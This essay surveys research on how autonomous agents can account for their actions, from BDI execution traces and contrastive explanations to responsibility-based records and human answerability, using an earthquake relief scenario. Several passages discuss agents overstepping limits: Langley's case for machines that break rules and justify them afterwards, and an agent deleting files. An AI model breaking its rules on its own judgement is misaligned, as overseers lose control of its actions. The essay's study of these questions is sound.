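Explanations may also not give Herbert the knowledge he needs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites findings that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether people can use them to check the output, and that explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Herbert can check April's work experience against her CV, but he can't easily check a claim about how soon people like her resign. If he wrongly accepts it, the explanation may have made him easier to blame without making him better at detecting discrimination. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also has a stricter version of the knowledge condition, which requires enough understanding of how the system functions, and the reasons for a single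 recommendation would hardly provide that.

The advantage of reasons over counterfactuals is a matter of degree. Herbert could ask how the system would rank April, with and without the bribe, if she had gone to a university that gave her no advantage. If the bribe still lowered her rank, that would show that it counts against her in its own right. Baum and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could work if people interpret them properly, and they leave the best way to present reasons to be determined by experiment.

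### Searching an agent's records for its reasons

A system can report its reasons most easily when programmers have built it to act on them. A BDI agent, for example, is a program that chooses actions based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Its programmers give it a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that the agent's beliefs and goals must satisfy, and a series of steps.

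In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues described a prototype that answers questions about such agents. They adapted a debugging tool that records an execution trace while the agent runs. The trace is a log of important events, such as a new belief, a new goal, the choice of a plan, or an action. Recording only these events slows the agent much less than copying its entire memory at every step.

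When a user asks about an action, the program searches backwards through the trace for the plan that contained the action, then for the beliefs that satisfied the plan's condition and the event that triggered the plan. If the user asks about a belief, the program checks whether it came from the agent's sensors, an earlier plan or the initial settings. It traces goals similarly. An agent may pursue several intentions at once, so each intention has a number, which prevents the program from explaining an action with a plan that the agent was following for another purpose.

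The search could continue back to the moment when someone switched the agent on, but few users would want to read the result, so by default the program stops once it has found why the agent selected a plan or formed an intention. The user can click on part of the answer to go further back. The program also leaves out that earlier steps in the plan succeeded, because Koeman and colleagues think users would not generally regard this as part of an explanation. A dictionary written for each application turns expressions such as "state(X)" into phrases such as "the robot is in state X".

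If S1 were an agent of this kind, a simplified trace might contain these events:

1. New goal: deliver supplies to zone X.
2. New belief: C3 is rescuing casualties on the direct route.
3. Conditions satisfied: rescue ranks above delivery, and the other route is clear.
4. Plan selected: give way, take the other route and deliver the supplies.
5. Action: turn onto the other route.
6. New belief: an obstacle blocks the route.
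7. Plan selected: ask for debris clearance and wait.

If the operator asks why S1 turned onto the other route, the program starts at the fifth event and works back. S1 might answer, "I turned onto the other route because I had selected a plan to give way. I selected that plan because I had to deliver supplies to zone X, C3 was rescuing casualties on the direct route, rescue takes priority over delivery, and I believed the other route was clear." The operator could then ask why S1 believed the route was clear, and learn that the belief came from a two-hour-old map.

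This is a much better answer than a set of sensor logs. But the operator also wants to know why S1 did not request a mapping flight, and the trace contains no such request from which the search could start. Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for later work. They had also not yet formally tested their explanations with users, although the developers of a program for inspecting oil rigs by drone thought their own users would find the explanations useful.

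### Why this action rather than another

A contrastive question asks why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a BDI agent can answer such questions. The method arranges the agent's goals, plans and actions in a tree and uses its desires, beliefs and preferences between options as reasons. It then removes whatever does not help explain the choice between the two actions, such as a goal that both would have served.

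Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the staff kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, and a colleague who has a coffee machine was out of her office. It also preferred its own card to a borrowed one, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, a contrastive explanation gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff compared the two kinds of explanation on 1,000 randomly generated trees. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same.

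Winikoff also ran an online experiment to test whether shorter explanations are better. Of 161 respondents, he excluded 30 who had failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104. Each participant read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Participants rated their trust in the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who received explanations also rated the explanations and their own understanding. At the end, everyone compared both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios.

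| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations | Explanations compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems | No significant difference |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | Lower with full explanations in 2 of 6 scenarios |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | Not measured |
| Perceived quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |
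| Preference | Contrastive in 2 scenarios, full in 2, neither in 2 | Not measured |

On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with no explanation. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.5, so explaining the behaviour made little difference to trust in either case. Some of the differences in the table only just reached statistical significance, and with so many comparisons a few may be due to chance.

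Trust is a doubtful measure of an explanation's success when the purpose is accountability. The systems in these scenarios behaved sensibly, so more trust was appropriate. If a system has behaved badly, an explanation that increases trust in it has misled the forum. Winikoff cites a 2021 study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues that measured something closer to what a forum needs. Participants who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than those who received ordinary answers to "why" questions, although they did not understand the vehicle significantly better.

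One of Winikoff's scenarios also shows that a contrastive explanation can address the wrong alternative. A drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation is that the drone flew there instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. This is true, but a supervisor would want to know why the drone was not guiding the rescuer. Participants preferred the full explanation here. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind, as the relief operator does when asking why S1 did not request a flight.

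### Systems with many components

A robot or driverless car usually combines several programs, which may work on quite different principles. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks further questions and learns that the image-processing component had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as human, so the car had given priority to avoiding the vehicles around it.

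The car's planning component ranks the safety of pedestrians above that of vehicles. It chose correctly given the information it had. If the investigator had heard only the component's reasons, the explanation would have been truthful, but the accident would have seemed unavoidable.

Winikoff proposes giving every component its own recorder and a program for producing explanations. The investigator would use a single interface that passes questions to the components. Whenever an answer relies on information from another component, it would include a link to that component so that the interface can send the next question there.

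It is often hard to tell which component an explanation should come from. The sensing component might rule out braking because of the car behind, a set of driving rules might then rule out a change of lane, and the planning component might choose the least bad option left, so that no single component made the decision. Contrastive questions are even harder to answer, because someone has to work out which component could have chosen the alternative. The recorders also have to store enough information without storing everything, and they have to resist tampering.

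The relief mission has the same problem on a larger scale. S1's trace can show that it received a map, but the reason the obstacle was missing from it lies with the mapping drones, which may come from another country and run entirely different software.

### When there are no stored reasons

Many autonomous systems learn their behaviour from data and have no list of beliefs and goals to search. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may have learned to do a task without anything like reasoning, as people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they balance. If it has something like reasons, they may be spread across its calculations in a form that people cannot understand.

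They reply by defining a motivating reason more loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output. A system can then act for a reason without being aware of it. When researchers cannot find the reasons inside a system, they can build a simpler model that gives similar outputs in similar cases and report that model's reasons. Winikoff mentions a related method in which researchers observe an agent's behaviour and attribute beliefs and intentions to it. Language models can also generate reasons in fluent prose, though these may have little to do with what produced the behaviour.

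Baum and colleagues compare such approximations with the reasons people give for their own actions, which also simplify a very complex process. *Making AI Intelligible* offers some support, arguing that we do not discover the content of human or artificial states by looking at their internal computational architecture. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its reasons. They take it as given that people adopt such systems for their good performance, but a forum usually asks for an explanation when a system has performed badly.

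The simpler model is also a risky substitute. Baum and colleagues require a reason explanation to report the information that actually contributed to the output, but two models can agree on all the cases researchers compare and still rely on different information. One hiring model might reject April because of her race and another because of her postcode. Either explanation may be enough to warn Herbert, who only has to decide whether to trust the advice. But a court deciding whether the system used race directly would need to know which explanation was true.

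### True reports of bad reasons

Even an accurate report of a system's reasons may not justify what the system did. If S1 had refused to give way because it ranked delivery above rescue, its reasons would explain the refusal and also show what was wrong with it. Defenders of the view can reply that a forum wants to learn the system's motivating reasons so that it can compare them with the normative ones.

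The comparison still requires a standard. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) separates two questions about why an act was right or wrong: which considerations counted for and against it, and why those considerations count at all. S1's trace can help with the first, because it records that C3 was rescuing casualties. To explain why a rescue matters more than a delivery, someone has to appeal to the mission's priorities or to a moral principle behind them.

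Programmers can store some of these standards in the agent. S1 already has a rule about mapping flights and can cite it. The computer scientist Pat Langley has proposed "justified agency", in which agents explain their conduct by the norms they followed. But an agent can report only the norms it has. Suppose the mission's rules required a new map after every aftershock, but nobody had entered this rule into S1. S1 could then give the operator all its reasons without revealing that it had broken the rule.

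## The view that the system must answer to its assigned responsibilities

A forum usually wants to know whether everyone with a responsibility in the matter fulfilled it. Some researchers therefore want explanations to be organised by responsibility, reporting what the system did about each one that applied. These explanations would still include causes and reasons, but as evidence of whether the system met its responsibilities.

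The case for this view is strongest when the complaint is about an omission, such as a car that failed to brake or a robot that failed to call for help. A program that searches an execution trace needs an event to start from, and an omission leaves none. A causal model can include omissions, but somebody could have prevented an accident in countless ways. Duties reduce these to a manageable number. If S1 had to report every delay of more than half an hour, the operator could ask about a missing report even though S1's log contains no record of one.

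Duties also help determine how much an explanation should include. S1's log may contain thousands of position readings, but to judge whether S1 gave way to a rescue as required, the operator needs little more than the times when S1 detected C3 and left the route.

People in organisations already talk about their work in terms of responsibilities. *Information requirements for enterprise systems* (2012) defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve or prevent something, for which the holder is accountable to some authority. The paper's examples from an emergency response include setting up local communications, evacuating casualties and dealing with the press. People find it easy to discuss their own responsibilities and those of others, so an explanation in the same terms might suit an operator who has never read S1's code.

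S1 can name its duties, report the facts that bear on them and offer a defence, while the operator reaches the verdict, just as a defendant can plead self-defence without deciding the case. Defenders of causal explanations would object that S1 should not judge itself, but this arrangement doesn't require it to. A more serious worry is that S1 might omit a duty it had broken, which is a good reason for someone else to keep the list of duties.

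### Agents that choose tasks by responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists at Manchester and Leeds worked on this idea in the Computational Agent Responsibility project. The University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* page dates the project from January 2022 to June 2024 and lists Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as its funder. The project started from the view that simple principles of right and wrong are insufficient for high-level decisions by autonomous systems. According to the University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* page, it aimed to produce a framework that philosophers could justify and engineers could implement and verify. In this framework, responsibilities would drive an agent's decisions and actions. The framework would also make "sophisticated explanations" possible.

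Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Forward Responsibility in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, worked out part of this for BDI agents. They define a responsibility as a task containing several goals that relate to one topic. A household robot's responsibility for cleaning, for example, contains the goals of cleaning the bathroom and cleaning the bedroom. Adopting the responsibility triggers a plan that pursues both goals and then drops the responsibility.

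Responsibilities also have ranks. The robot's responsibility for safety, which covers the front-door lock and searching for trip hazards, ranks above cleaning and cooking. When the robot has several intentions, it favours those that serve the higher-ranked responsibility. Cardoso and colleagues warn that this can lead to starvation, where a task never gets its turn. For example, if the robot keeps finding hazards, it may never clean the bathroom.

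Several robots can share a responsibility. Each one broadcasts a message when it adopts or drops the responsibility, and once enough robots have adopted it, any others become backups. Cardoso and colleagues write in their abstract that an agent can commit to a shared responsibility or not depending on whether too few or too many others are engaged with it. A record of these messages would be valuable to a forum. If two robots shared the search for trip hazards and a visitor fell over a toy, the record would show which robot had the job at the time and whether it had dropped the job before the backup took over.

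In *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher use a broader model, in which a responsibility can contain tasks to complete, properties to maintain and further responsibilities. In the earthquake case, one property to maintain is that the map is current, and the mapping drones could fail to maintain it even if they completed every scheduled flight.

The evidence of working software is modest. Cardoso and colleagues extended the formal rules of an existing agent programming language but left the implementation for later. Collenette and colleagues link to a public repository called ResponsibilitySimulation, which suggests that they at least ran simulations. Both papers concentrate on how responsibilities affect what agents do next. An agent that chooses tasks based on its responsibilities would have the right records for explaining its choices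 afterwards, but a supervisor or a court might not find the explanations useful.

### What the explanation would contain

The explanation would first have to specify which responsibility applied, in enough detail to show what it required. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) points out that an agent whose role includes some activity has to act without waiting to be asked, because the organisation assumes that it will eventually act. In the earthquake case, the operator noticed the late delivery without being told. If S1's role included keeping deliveries on schedule, S1 should perhaps have raised the alarm itself. If S1 only had to drive where the plan sent it, the duty to watch the schedule belonged to someone else or to nobody.

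The explanation should also say who assigned the responsibility, since the mistake may lie in the assignment. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picnic for which Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. If Alice is an autonomous vehicle, whoever gives it the job has to make sure that it can do the job in the expected conditions. If the vehicle fails on a flooded road, the mistake may have been sending it there. A duty may also be owed to someone other than the person who assigned it. The relief mission told S1 to deliver the supplies, but S1 owed that duty to the wounded, who needed them.

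Another item is anything that took priority over the responsibility. If the explanation left out the rule that rescue comes before delivery, S1's decision to leave the direct route would look like negligence.

The forum also needs to know what the agent knew. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) distinguishes three ways an agent can be responsible for a past outcome. It is causally responsible if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it also did so intentionally. By these definitions, S1 was informationally responsible for the first hour of the delay, since it knew that the other route was slower, but only causally responsible for the remaining hours. Each category has a passive form for agents that allow an outcome they could have prevented.

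Ramírez Abarca adds the agent's obligations, which can be objective or subjective. In his logic, one action dominates another if, roughly, it turns out at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in some cases. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it, and the agent ought to do whatever all its optimal actions have in common. Objective obligations depend on comparing the actions in the actual situation, and subjective ones on comparing them in every situation the agent could not tell apart from it.

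Suppose S1 could either drive on or ask for a mapping flight, ignoring its rule about such requests. The route was blocked, so S1 objectively ought to have asked for the flight, assuming the flight would have found the obstacle. But S1 could not tell a blocked route from a clear one, and on a clear route the flight would only have wasted time. Neither action is better in both situations, so both are subjectively optimal, and S1 had no subjective obligation to ask. An explanation that left out what S1 knew could not separate these two verdicts.

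The next thing to explain is what the agent did to meet the responsibility. Cranefield and Oren would have an agent record, for each decision, the relevant state of the world, the options it considered, its justification for the one it chose, and the results. Recording the rejected options matters because it distinguishes an agent that never considered calling for help from one that considered it and had grounds not to.

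Responsibility may also pass from one party to another during a task. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026), which concerns software that people and AI agents write together, proposes recording who proposed, authorised, verified and accepted each change. Without such records, responsibility tends to fall on whoever is easiest to name. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the output no matter how much the agent did alone. The paper recommends distinguishing responsibility for initiating an action, approving the plan, executing the change and deploying the result, and doing so during normal work instead of after a failure. In the earthquake case, S1 passed responsibility for the obstacle to D8. Whether D8 took too long depends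 on when it accepted the job and what it had to abandon.

Finally, the agent has to tell the forum whether it is offering a justification or an excuse for its conduct. A justification is a claim that the agent acted rightly in the circumstances, and an excuse is a claim that it deserves little or no blame for acting wrongly. If the agent has neither, it can only admit that it failed. The operator can test a justification by examining the rule it appeals to, but has to test an excuse by finding out what the agent could have known.

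### S1's answers to the operator

In Cranefield and Oren's story, the operator gets this information by asking a series of questions. S1 first gives its path plan and explains that C3 was on the more direct route. The operator confirms with C3 that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue, then asks S1 about the rest of the delay and learns about the unmapped obstacle.

The operator's last question is why S1 did not request a special mapping flight. S1 answers with its norm on such requests, which we can write as

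request a flight only if priority > 5 and map age ≥ 24 hours

The map was too recent, so the norm ruled out a request. Arranged by responsibility, S1's answers are as follows:

| Responsibility | What S1 knew | What S1 did | Outcome and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies to zone X | C3 was on the direct route; the map showed no obstacle on the other | Took the other route and waited there for D8 | Unmet for hours; excuse: the obstacle was not on the map |
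| Give way to casualty rescue | C3 was carrying out a high-priority rescue | Left the direct route | Met; justification for the first hour of delay |
| Request mapping flights only under the stated conditions | The priority was above 5; the map was two hours old | Made no request | Met; justification: the norm ruled out a request |

The last row shows the operator the remedy, which is to lower the age limit to one hour for all the robots because an earthquake makes maps unreliable so quickly.

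An explanation limited to physical causes would have identified only the obstacle, and the natural response would have been to clear it. A search for faults would have found none in S1, because it had followed its rules. The operator discovered the norm by asking about an option S1 had not taken and being told why it was ruled out. Someone who already knows about the norm can add its age limit to a causal model and show that a lower limit would have helped, but the model does not explain why anyone should have thought to include the limit.

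The norm restricts when a robot may ask for a flight but never requires it to ask. Under the new limit, a robot with a two-hour-old map could still drive into an obstacle without asking for help, and truthfully report that it had broken no rule. If the operator wants robots to check a doubtful route, the norm has to require them to. An explanation should therefore make clear whether a norm required, allowed or forbade the action.

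The operator sends the large drone with the supplies and also orders the mapping drones to fly more often for a week. The second order postpones the mapping drones' maintenance and later puts several of them out of action. S1's answers were adequate for judging S1 but did not cover maintenance. Before changing anyone's duties, a forum needs to know which other duties the change would affect.

### Agreeing beforehand who owes an account

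The computer scientist Matteo Baldoni and several colleagues have tried to build such relationships into a multi-agent system before it starts work. Cranefield and Oren summarise five principles that they consider necessary, though not sufficient, for determining who is accountable:

1. Agents interact within an organisation.
2. An agent joins the organisation by taking on a role.
3. The agent knows which powers the role carries before it takes the role on.
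4. The agent can be accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. The agent may specify the resources it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation may provide or refuse them.

Under the fifth principle, if an agent knows too little about a goal and asks for too few resources, and the organisation accepts its terms, the agent is accountable if the goal turns out to be impossible. This is because the agent declared the goal achievable when it stated what it needed. If S1 had accepted the delivery on condition that its map was less than a day old, it would have had to answer for asking for so little. If it had asked for an hourly map and the mission had refused, the operator would have had to question whoever refused. The principle gives agents a reason to think about what they need, but it seems harsh on an agent whose designers never gave it the means to estimate how quickly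 maps go out of date.

Baldoni and colleagues record the details in an accountability agreement, which is a kind of norm. It specifies the task, the agent that gives the account, the agent that receives it, the condition under which the recipient may ask for it, and one or more templates for it. An agreement for the relief mission might let the operator demand an account from S1 whenever a delivery was more than 30 minutes late, with a template that required the planned route and each change to it, with the reason. The template partly addresses the worry about selective reporting, because S1 would not choose what to include.

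A complex task may consist of many smaller ones that different agents perform. Baldoni and colleagues therefore arrange the agreements in a tree. Each agent's account is a sequence of events, and an agent higher in the tree combines the accounts of the subtasks into an account of the whole. In the earthquake case, the mapping drones could report when they had last surveyed the route, and D8 could report when it had received and finished its job. An agent that coordinated the delivery could combine these reports with S1's and pass the result to the operator.

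A simpler example shows why the combining matters. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, describe a cash machine run by two programs. One takes the customer's input and pays out the money, while the other, the parser, converts the input from text into a number. If a customer types "one hundred" instead of "100", the conversion fails, and the parser can explain the failure only by reporting that the first character was a letter. This is correct but unhelpful, since the parser has no information about where the text came from or what it was for. The first program has that information, so if it receives the parser's report, it can work out that the customer made a mistake and ask for the amount again.

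Baldoni and colleagues give accountability two dimensions. The normative dimension covers one agent's right to ask for an account and the other's readiness to give it. The structural dimension requires that the agent giving the account had control over the process and was aware of the situation. Control includes being able to get the necessary information from other agents that are themselves accountable. S1 could be accountable for the whole delivery in this sense only if the mapping drones had to answer its questions about the map.

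Baldoni and colleagues show formally that a workflow can withstand a known kind of disruption if the designers add a recovery strategy for the account that reports it. They have implemented their approach by extending JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems, so it is more developed than anything in the Manchester and Leeds papers. Cranefield and Oren regard it as a practical way to carry out the information phase of accountability. But it assumes that agents are fairly similar and share a view of the task, and that a single report of events is enough. Robots from different countries may not share a view of the task, and the operator's most useful question, about the mapping flight, arose only after S1 had answered the others.

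### Agents that can take part in a dispute

Cranefield and Oren want agents that can cope with such questions. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, an earlier paper they wrote with Vasconcelos, lists what this would require. The agent must understand what others expect of it and plan accordingly. It must be able to answer questions about its past decisions, which means keeping enough information to do so. It must be able to argue, because the other party may challenge its beliefs, plans, norms and values. It must be able to change its own decision-making when the outcome requires it, as S1 does when it adopts the new age limit. If its actions affect people, it must consider how much they value different things.

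Few of these abilities exist in a form that would work among unfamiliar agents, and Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda. One problem is deciding when to ask for an account. If a taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late, the passenger has grounds for complaint, but pursuing it takes time and effort, which may be worthwhile if the passenger missed an expensive flight. An agent acting as a forum would have to estimate the time and effort involved and the benefits, including benefits to people who were not involved in the incident.

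A remedy can also be imposed on agents that don't need it. After one of the relief operation's mapping drones lost its charge in cold weather and crashed, the operator required every drone to adopt a new battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren compare this with the paperwork that universities accumulate after failures. They want ways to direct remedies at the agents that have proved to need them.

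They also suggest testing the necessary skills in simulations like the earthquake scenario. Tests could check whether an agent can tell that an account soundly explains the behaviour it observed, and whether it can work out from an account that its own picture of the world differs from the speaker's. They add that large language models might advise on judgements and remedies, since the models' training text contains many examples of people holding each other to account, but that researchers would first have to reduce the models' tendency to invent things.

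### Breaking a rule and justifying it

S1 followed its rule about mapping flights while the wounded got worse. A person in its place might have asked for the flight anyway and defended the decision later. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, wants machines that can do the same. His example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control. Afterwards, the driver explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than traffic laws or politeness to other drivers.

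Langley builds his proposal from two simpler abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. The driver's explanation fits this definition because it consists almost entirely of norms, including those he broke and the one he thought outweighed them.

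Langley hypothesizes that any system with the first two abilities will also have the third, without additional machinery. Programmers could represent norms in much the same way as goals, so a program that explains how an agent pursued its goals could also explain how it respected norms. He proposes testing this by adding the two abilities to an existing agent, first separately and then together, and checking whether the combined system gives acceptable answers about norms. The hypothesis could fail if norms differ from goals in ways that require richer explanations.

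The driver's defence rests on a general norm that a court would recognise but that a list of assigned duties would lack. Nobody had assigned him the task of saving his friend, and no traffic rule specified when he could use the pavement. The court can also dispute this defence. It might accept that saving a life outranks a speed limit and still ask whether he could have called an ambulance, or whether he put pedestrians in as much danger as his passenger.

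Justified rule-breaking can also be useful to the organisation. Baldoni and colleagues observe that violations sometimes improve a system, because the violator's account may reveal a gap in the rules. If S1 had requested the flight and explained why, the operator might have learned that the age limit was too high before anyone suffered. But the operator would have reason to fear a fleet of robots that broke rules whenever they could construct a defence. The mission could require a robot to ask permission to break a rule when there is time, and to report the violation immediately when there isn't.

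### Duties that nobody wrote down

All these proposals assume that the relevant responsibilities are known, but organisations never write down everything they expect. *Models for responsibility assignment* notes that every system leaves some flexibility over who does what, and that responsibilities are always open to negotiation. An agent that answers only for its listed responsibilities may therefore perform very badly without its account showing any fault.

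In the relief operation, for example, the temperature fell sharply the day after the late delivery, and a mapping drone crashed when its battery ran down. The drone had fulfilled its written duties, including the required battery check, but that check did not account for temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country.

Human forums often deal with such gaps by appealing to best practice. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city council that maintains its storm drains to cope with the heaviest rain expected once in 20 years. After a once-in-a-century flood, the council can defend itself more easily if other cities maintain theirs to the same standard. Without some such standard, agents could blame every failure on bad luck. Cranefield and Oren leave open whether a computer could represent best practice as a set of norms, or would also need the evidence and arguments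 behind it.

Some responsibilities involve needs that change over time. A robot that keeps an office kitchen clean should clean it more often when a major deadline approaches, even if its instructions say once a day. To explain a filthy kitchen, the robot would have to show that it had paid attention to how people were using the room.

An incomplete list of responsibilities is still useful. *Models for responsibility assignment* argues that making responsibilities explicit gives designers, users and managers a shared understanding of who does what, and can expose weak points. If the list for the relief mission had no entry for checking batteries in cold weather, somebody comparing it with the forecast might have noticed the omission. A forum can also learn from an account that cites no relevant duty, if it asks whether there should have been one. But the forum is then judging the people who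 wrote the list, and the system's account can only help it identify what to investigate.

### Duties that conflict

A ranking resolves some conflicts, as when C3 took priority over S1. But a strict ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake. In the earthquake case, people in zone X got much worse while they waited for supplies, so the delivery also affected whether they recovered. Under a strict ranking, C3 would have taken priority even if this sped it up by one minute and delayed supplies to the wounded by six hours. Cardoso and colleagues, whose household robot uses ranks of this kind, list conflicts between responsibilities among the topics they still have to study.

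Langley would let agents attach numerical values to norms and adjust those values to the circumstances. A robot could then weigh a minute of C3's time against six hours of S1's. This probably leads to better decisions, but it makes the explanation harder to judge. If S1 reports that giving way scored 8 and staying on the route scored 6, the operator will want to know who chose the numbers and why. With the ranking, the operator had at least set the priority and could defend it to others.

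Sharing a duty can also make agents less accountable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend some overlap, because a system is fragile if only one agent can perform a vital task. After a failure, however, two agents that share a task can each blame the other unless they recorded who was to act first and when the other had to step in.

### Systems that learned their behaviour

A neural network that has learned to drive from recordings may contain no entry for the duty to give way. A program could describe the network's slowing down at a junction as giving way, but that would be an interpretation. Langley accepts only explanations that give real insight into why an agent acted, and rejects plausible stories made up afterwards. He concludes that opaque policies learned from large datasets are not enough. His requirement would exclude many of the systems that people most want explained, including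 agents built on language models.

One way to avoid the problem is to put the responsibilities outside the learned part of the system. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method called probabilistic agentic programming, which departs from the BDI tradition of starting with an agent's beliefs and goals. Programmers first ask what the agent may do, on whose authority, with which tools and memory, when a person has to approve, and what evidence the trace must contain. Responsibility here combines a written mandate, contracts that the software enforces, and the attribution of each action to an agent. The paper leaves legal accountability to the organisations involved.

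Suppose such an agent deletes a customer's files. The record could show that the agent had permission to do so, who had granted it and whether anyone had to approve the deletion first. A forum could use this to find out which duties applied and who had neglected a check, without understanding the language model. The record would not show why the model chose to delete the files, so the forum would still have trouble deciding between an excuse and an admission.

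Another partial reply is that companies publish documents describing how they want their language models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules take precedence over instructions from an application's developer, which take precedence over instructions from its users. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also distinguishes between the company, the businesses that deploy its models and the users. It relies more on explaining values and on the model's judgement than on fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions.

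A forum can learn from these documents what the developer expected of the model, who may give it instructions and whose instructions come first. An outsider can compare them with the model's conduct, which isn't possible for most neural networks. They are too general to contain the duties of a particular job, such as updating a map every hour, so the forum would also need the instructions from the deploying business and the user. Since companies revise the documents, it would need the version that applied when the model acted.

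They also differ from the stored norm that S1 cited. S1's program checked the age of its map against the norm before deciding, so the norm controlled whether S1 could request a flight. Training only aims to make a language model behave as the document describes, so the model may quote a rule that had no effect on its output. This remains a concern even when developers train models to report their own non-compliance. If the model breaks the rule, the document shows that its conduct fell short of what the company intended, but the company had the duty to train and test it properly.

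## The view that only people can give the account

Nobody can fine or dismiss a language model for breaking its developer's rules, or make it regret doing so. Some researchers therefore conclude that the people and organisations that built, deployed and supervised a system must give the account of what it did. In their view, the system can supply evidence for that account but is the wrong party to ask for it.

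The argument relies on Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor owes a forum a justification and may face consequences. A robot has no money, freedom or career to lose, so any penalty falls on its owner. It also seems unable to owe anyone a justification. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), Porter, Ryan and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do, and add that no legal system recognises them as persons. In their framework, an AI system can have tasks, but only people and institutions can have moral or legal duties.

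Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) take the same position on robots in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, which came out of a 2023 seminar in Germany for roboticists, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. They accept that a robot can be directly causally responsible for what it does in the physical world, but consider it generally clear that responsible robotics is about human responsibility. They also distinguish understanding why a robot behaved as it did from accountability, and consider accountability especially important when fairness requires the robot to override some people's legitimate interests. In the earthquake case, S1 could report that it had put rescue above delivery, but the operator would have to defend that priority.

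The claim about choice is disputable, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can choose otherwise in the relevant sense. The point about sanctions is stronger. A company has no feelings either, but a fine takes its money and affects the people who own and run it. Someone could give a robot a fund for paying damages, but losing the money would matter to whoever had paid it in, not to the robot.

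### Answering for what an agent did alone

When an agent acts without supervision, the person who has to answer for a decision did not make it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* illustrates this problem with a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests. Checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect everything she cares about.

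The paper therefore proposes that she write an agenda before the agent starts work. The agenda states what the agent is for, what it is authorised to do, which considerations it must weigh, and when it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Suppose the agent declines so many meetings that a student loses his supervision. The group leader can give her account without knowing why the agent declined any particular meeting. She has to show that her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, such as mentoring, and that she inspected the agent's work as thoroughly as the risks warranted. Her account consists of the agenda and the records of the agent's actions and her inspections. She can offer a justification or an excuse, or reply that her role did not require her to prevent the harm or that the agent did not cause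 it. If none of these replies is available, she can only acknowledge the failure or apologise. The student still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

She owes him this answer even if she did everything right. The paper calls this strict moral answerability, following the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, which excludes unforeseeable ones. Kiener replies that the group leader had an earlier opportunity, because she could take precautions against harms of that type. How convincing this is depends on how broadly one describes the type. She could certainly take precautions against leaks of confidential drafts, but if the type is "harm caused by email", almost any harm from an email would count as one she had an opportunity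 to avoid.

Sometimes the company that supplied the agent has to answer instead, because its software distorted an adequate agenda or failed to make the agent keep to it. The group leader and the company may also both have to answer in full, because one being answerable does not make the other less so. The Shapley value, by contrast, divides a fixed amount of responsibility among the parties.

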